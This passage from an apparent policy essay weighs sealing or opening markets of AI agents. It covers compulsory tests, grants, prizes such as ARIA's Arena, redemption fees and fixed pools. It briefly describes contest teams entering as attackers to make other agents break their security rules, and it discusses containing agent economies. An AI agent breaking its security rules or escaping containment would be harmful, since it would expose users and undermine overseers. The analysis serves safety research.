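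Nobody can yet estimate the chance of a market failure among AI agents to within one in 2,800. People who agree entirely about incentives may therefore still disagree about the boundary, because they expect different worst cases. Someone who takes trillion-dollar failures seriously has good reason to keep the economy sealed until tests have narrowed the range of estimates, while someone who thinks the worst case is a billion dollars has little reason to.

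A sealed market can still have participants if a regulator requires firms to use it, as with the sealed tests that Tomašev and colleagues suggest for higher-risk sectors. The firm's return is then access to the open market. An agent that will make $300 a month in profit there recovers the $1,200 cost of a month's test in four months. Firms will readily pay that, but they will probably do only as much testing as the rule requires, using whichever agent is most likely to pass.

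The same paper also calls for pilot programmes in regulatory sandboxes, where firms, researchers and regulators would run small agent economies under supervision, followed by gradual rollouts. These pilots are contained but not fully sealed, since agents that run a campus energy grid, for example, affect the real electricity supply even if they never handle money. The proposal therefore supports sealing as an early stage more than it supports permanent sealing.

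### Grants and prizes

The other way to fill a sealed market is to fund it from outside. Charities and public bodies have begun to fund something like this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* calls for environments in which populations of advanced agents interact over long periods under realistic economic constraints. These environments must let researchers safely study dangerous collective behaviour without any risk of uncontrolled deployment, and must make clear under what conditions outsiders should trust the results.

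The money comes from a joint fund of up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists testbeds, including virtual marketplaces, as one of its four priorities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* justifies the funding on the grounds that market forces will solve some problems but others will "fall through the gaps". That seems right for research on crashes and collusion, because a firm that pays to find out how agent markets fail makes everyone else safer too and gets only a small part of the benefit.

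These sums are plenty for experiments but far too small for an economy. The largest grants are $1 million over one or two years. Spread over two years, one such grant would cover the $900 monthly bills of about 46 agents. The whole fund would cover about 460, if it paid for nothing else.

A funder with a larger budget might offer every firm $600 a month for each agent it sends. As with the 80 percent fee, an agent's net cost falls to $600, so the firm sends 100 agents and the funder pays it $60,000 a month. Because the firm redeems no credits, a crash inside the market cannot change what the firm receives.

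But the grant pays a deployer even if its agent does nothing, whereas under the fee the agent has to earn credits before its deployer gets anything. If an agent costs $50 a month to run, a firm could send a thousand idle ones and make a profit of $550 on each. The funder would have to define what counts as a capable, active agent, and firms would build agents that just met the definition.

The funder could also skip the firms and run the agents itself. At $900 each, the 75 extra agents would cost $67,500 a month, only $7,500 more than the grants. The main reason to pay firms instead is that they would bring agents the funder could not have built, with strategies it had not thought of. That variety is useful in a market set up to study how strangers' agents behave together, but a flat payment per agent doesn't encourage it.

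Prizes address the problem of idle agents. The most ambitious scheme so far comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder with a £49.8 million programme on how agents can deal securely with others they have no reason to trust. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) earmarks about £10 million of that for an "Arena" where teams from anywhere in the world can compete. ARIA tentatively plans to set aside £250,000 a quarter for individual challenges and £1 million for the winner of each season.

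In its request, ARIA recognises the problem with paying participants just for being present. An agent that never interacts with anybody never leaks anything, so it is perfectly secure but useless. ARIA therefore plans to score each agent on both whether it completes its tasks and whether it keeps to its security rules. Other teams can enter as attackers, whose only aim is to make someone else's agent break those rules. This suits a test market well, since finding a fault is often the most useful result.

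A prize can attract nearly as many agents as a grant for the same money. Suppose ten firms compete for $600,000 a month, which is what the grants would cost for ten firms, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the agents. Adding the information return to the standard contest model, each firm stops when

6,000/√*n* + 54,000/*n* = 1,200

The result is about 93 agents per firm, compared with 100 under the grant. In a real contest, a firm would spend some of that money on better agents rather than more agents, which is probably what the funder wants.

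Prizes favour firms that can afford to lose, and they reward whatever the judges measure. ARIA expects to keep revising its scoring, and lists fake identities on the leaderboard among the threats its partner must guard against. A prize for the largest balance of credits would also be a form of redemption, and would give firms the same reasons to cheat inside the market. Its advantage over ordinary redemption is that the amount paid out is fixed in advance, however the market behaves.

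ARIA has since moved away from sealing the Arena. It first planned to launch it in October 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* now describes a physical space in Britain where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. One of its builders is Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machines. ARIA has millions of pounds to spend on participation, but it has also decided to let agents sell their work outside the Arena. It presumably wants the realism more than the firms' investment, but its choice suggests that opening the boundary and paying firms to take part work better together.

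### Which channel, and how wide

Whether to open the boundary depends partly on what could come through it. Money is the easiest to control because an operator can count it, limit it and hold it for a month, and the direct loss from a theft is never more than the amount that leaves. Work is harder to control because the harm it can do depends little on its price. A $20 piece of code could shut down a warehouse, and a bad forecast could unbalance a power grid.

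This makes it hard to open only the safer channel. If no work leaves, nobody outside has a reason to pay for it, so any money that firms take out has to come from a sponsor. An operator that wants the market to pay for itself must therefore accept the risks of letting work out. One that considers those risks too great must rely on grants, prizes or a compulsory test. An operator that trusts its checks on work but fears financial contagion can release the work and keep the credits sealed, which will suit firms that can use what the agents make.

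The other consideration is whether a small opening will stay small. In the example, deployment is extremely sensitive to the fee:

| Redemption fee | Agents per firm | Money leaving per firm per month |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 44 | $13,200 |
| 80 percent | 100 | $60,000 |
| 70 percent | 400 | $360,000 |
| 65 percent | 1,600 | $1,680,000 |
| 60 percent | No limit | No limit |

Cutting the fee by just 10 points, from 80 to 70 percent, lets out six times as much money, though in practice falling earnings would make the increase much smaller. Even so, firms that already hold credits will press for such cuts, and a rival operator can attract their agents by offering a lower fee.

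The opening can also widen without anybody changing the rules. If cheaper computing lowers the full cost of an agent from $1,200 to $1,000, the firm facing an 80 percent fee sends 225 agents instead of 100, and takes out $135,000 a month instead of $60,000. Even an operator that set its fee carefully at the start would have to keep raising it as computing got cheaper to stop that amount from growing.

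A fixed pool would be more stable. The operator sets aside, say, $60,000 per firm each month and divides it among the credits that firms hand in. At first each agent brings out $600 and each firm sends 100 agents, as under the fee. When the cost of an agent falls to $1,000, each firm sends 128, each credit is worth a little less, and the total outflow stays the same. As with a prize, everyone knows the largest possible outflow beforehand, but a pool also pays the firms that come second and third.

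The pool limits only the money, and only while the operator refuses to enlarge it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that how far an agent economy can be insulated depends on its share of all economic activity. If hospitals and warehouses come to rely on what the agents produce, closing the work channel in an emergency would harm them. An operator that wants to be able to close it would have to limit how much outsiders depend on the market, as well as how much firms can take out of it.
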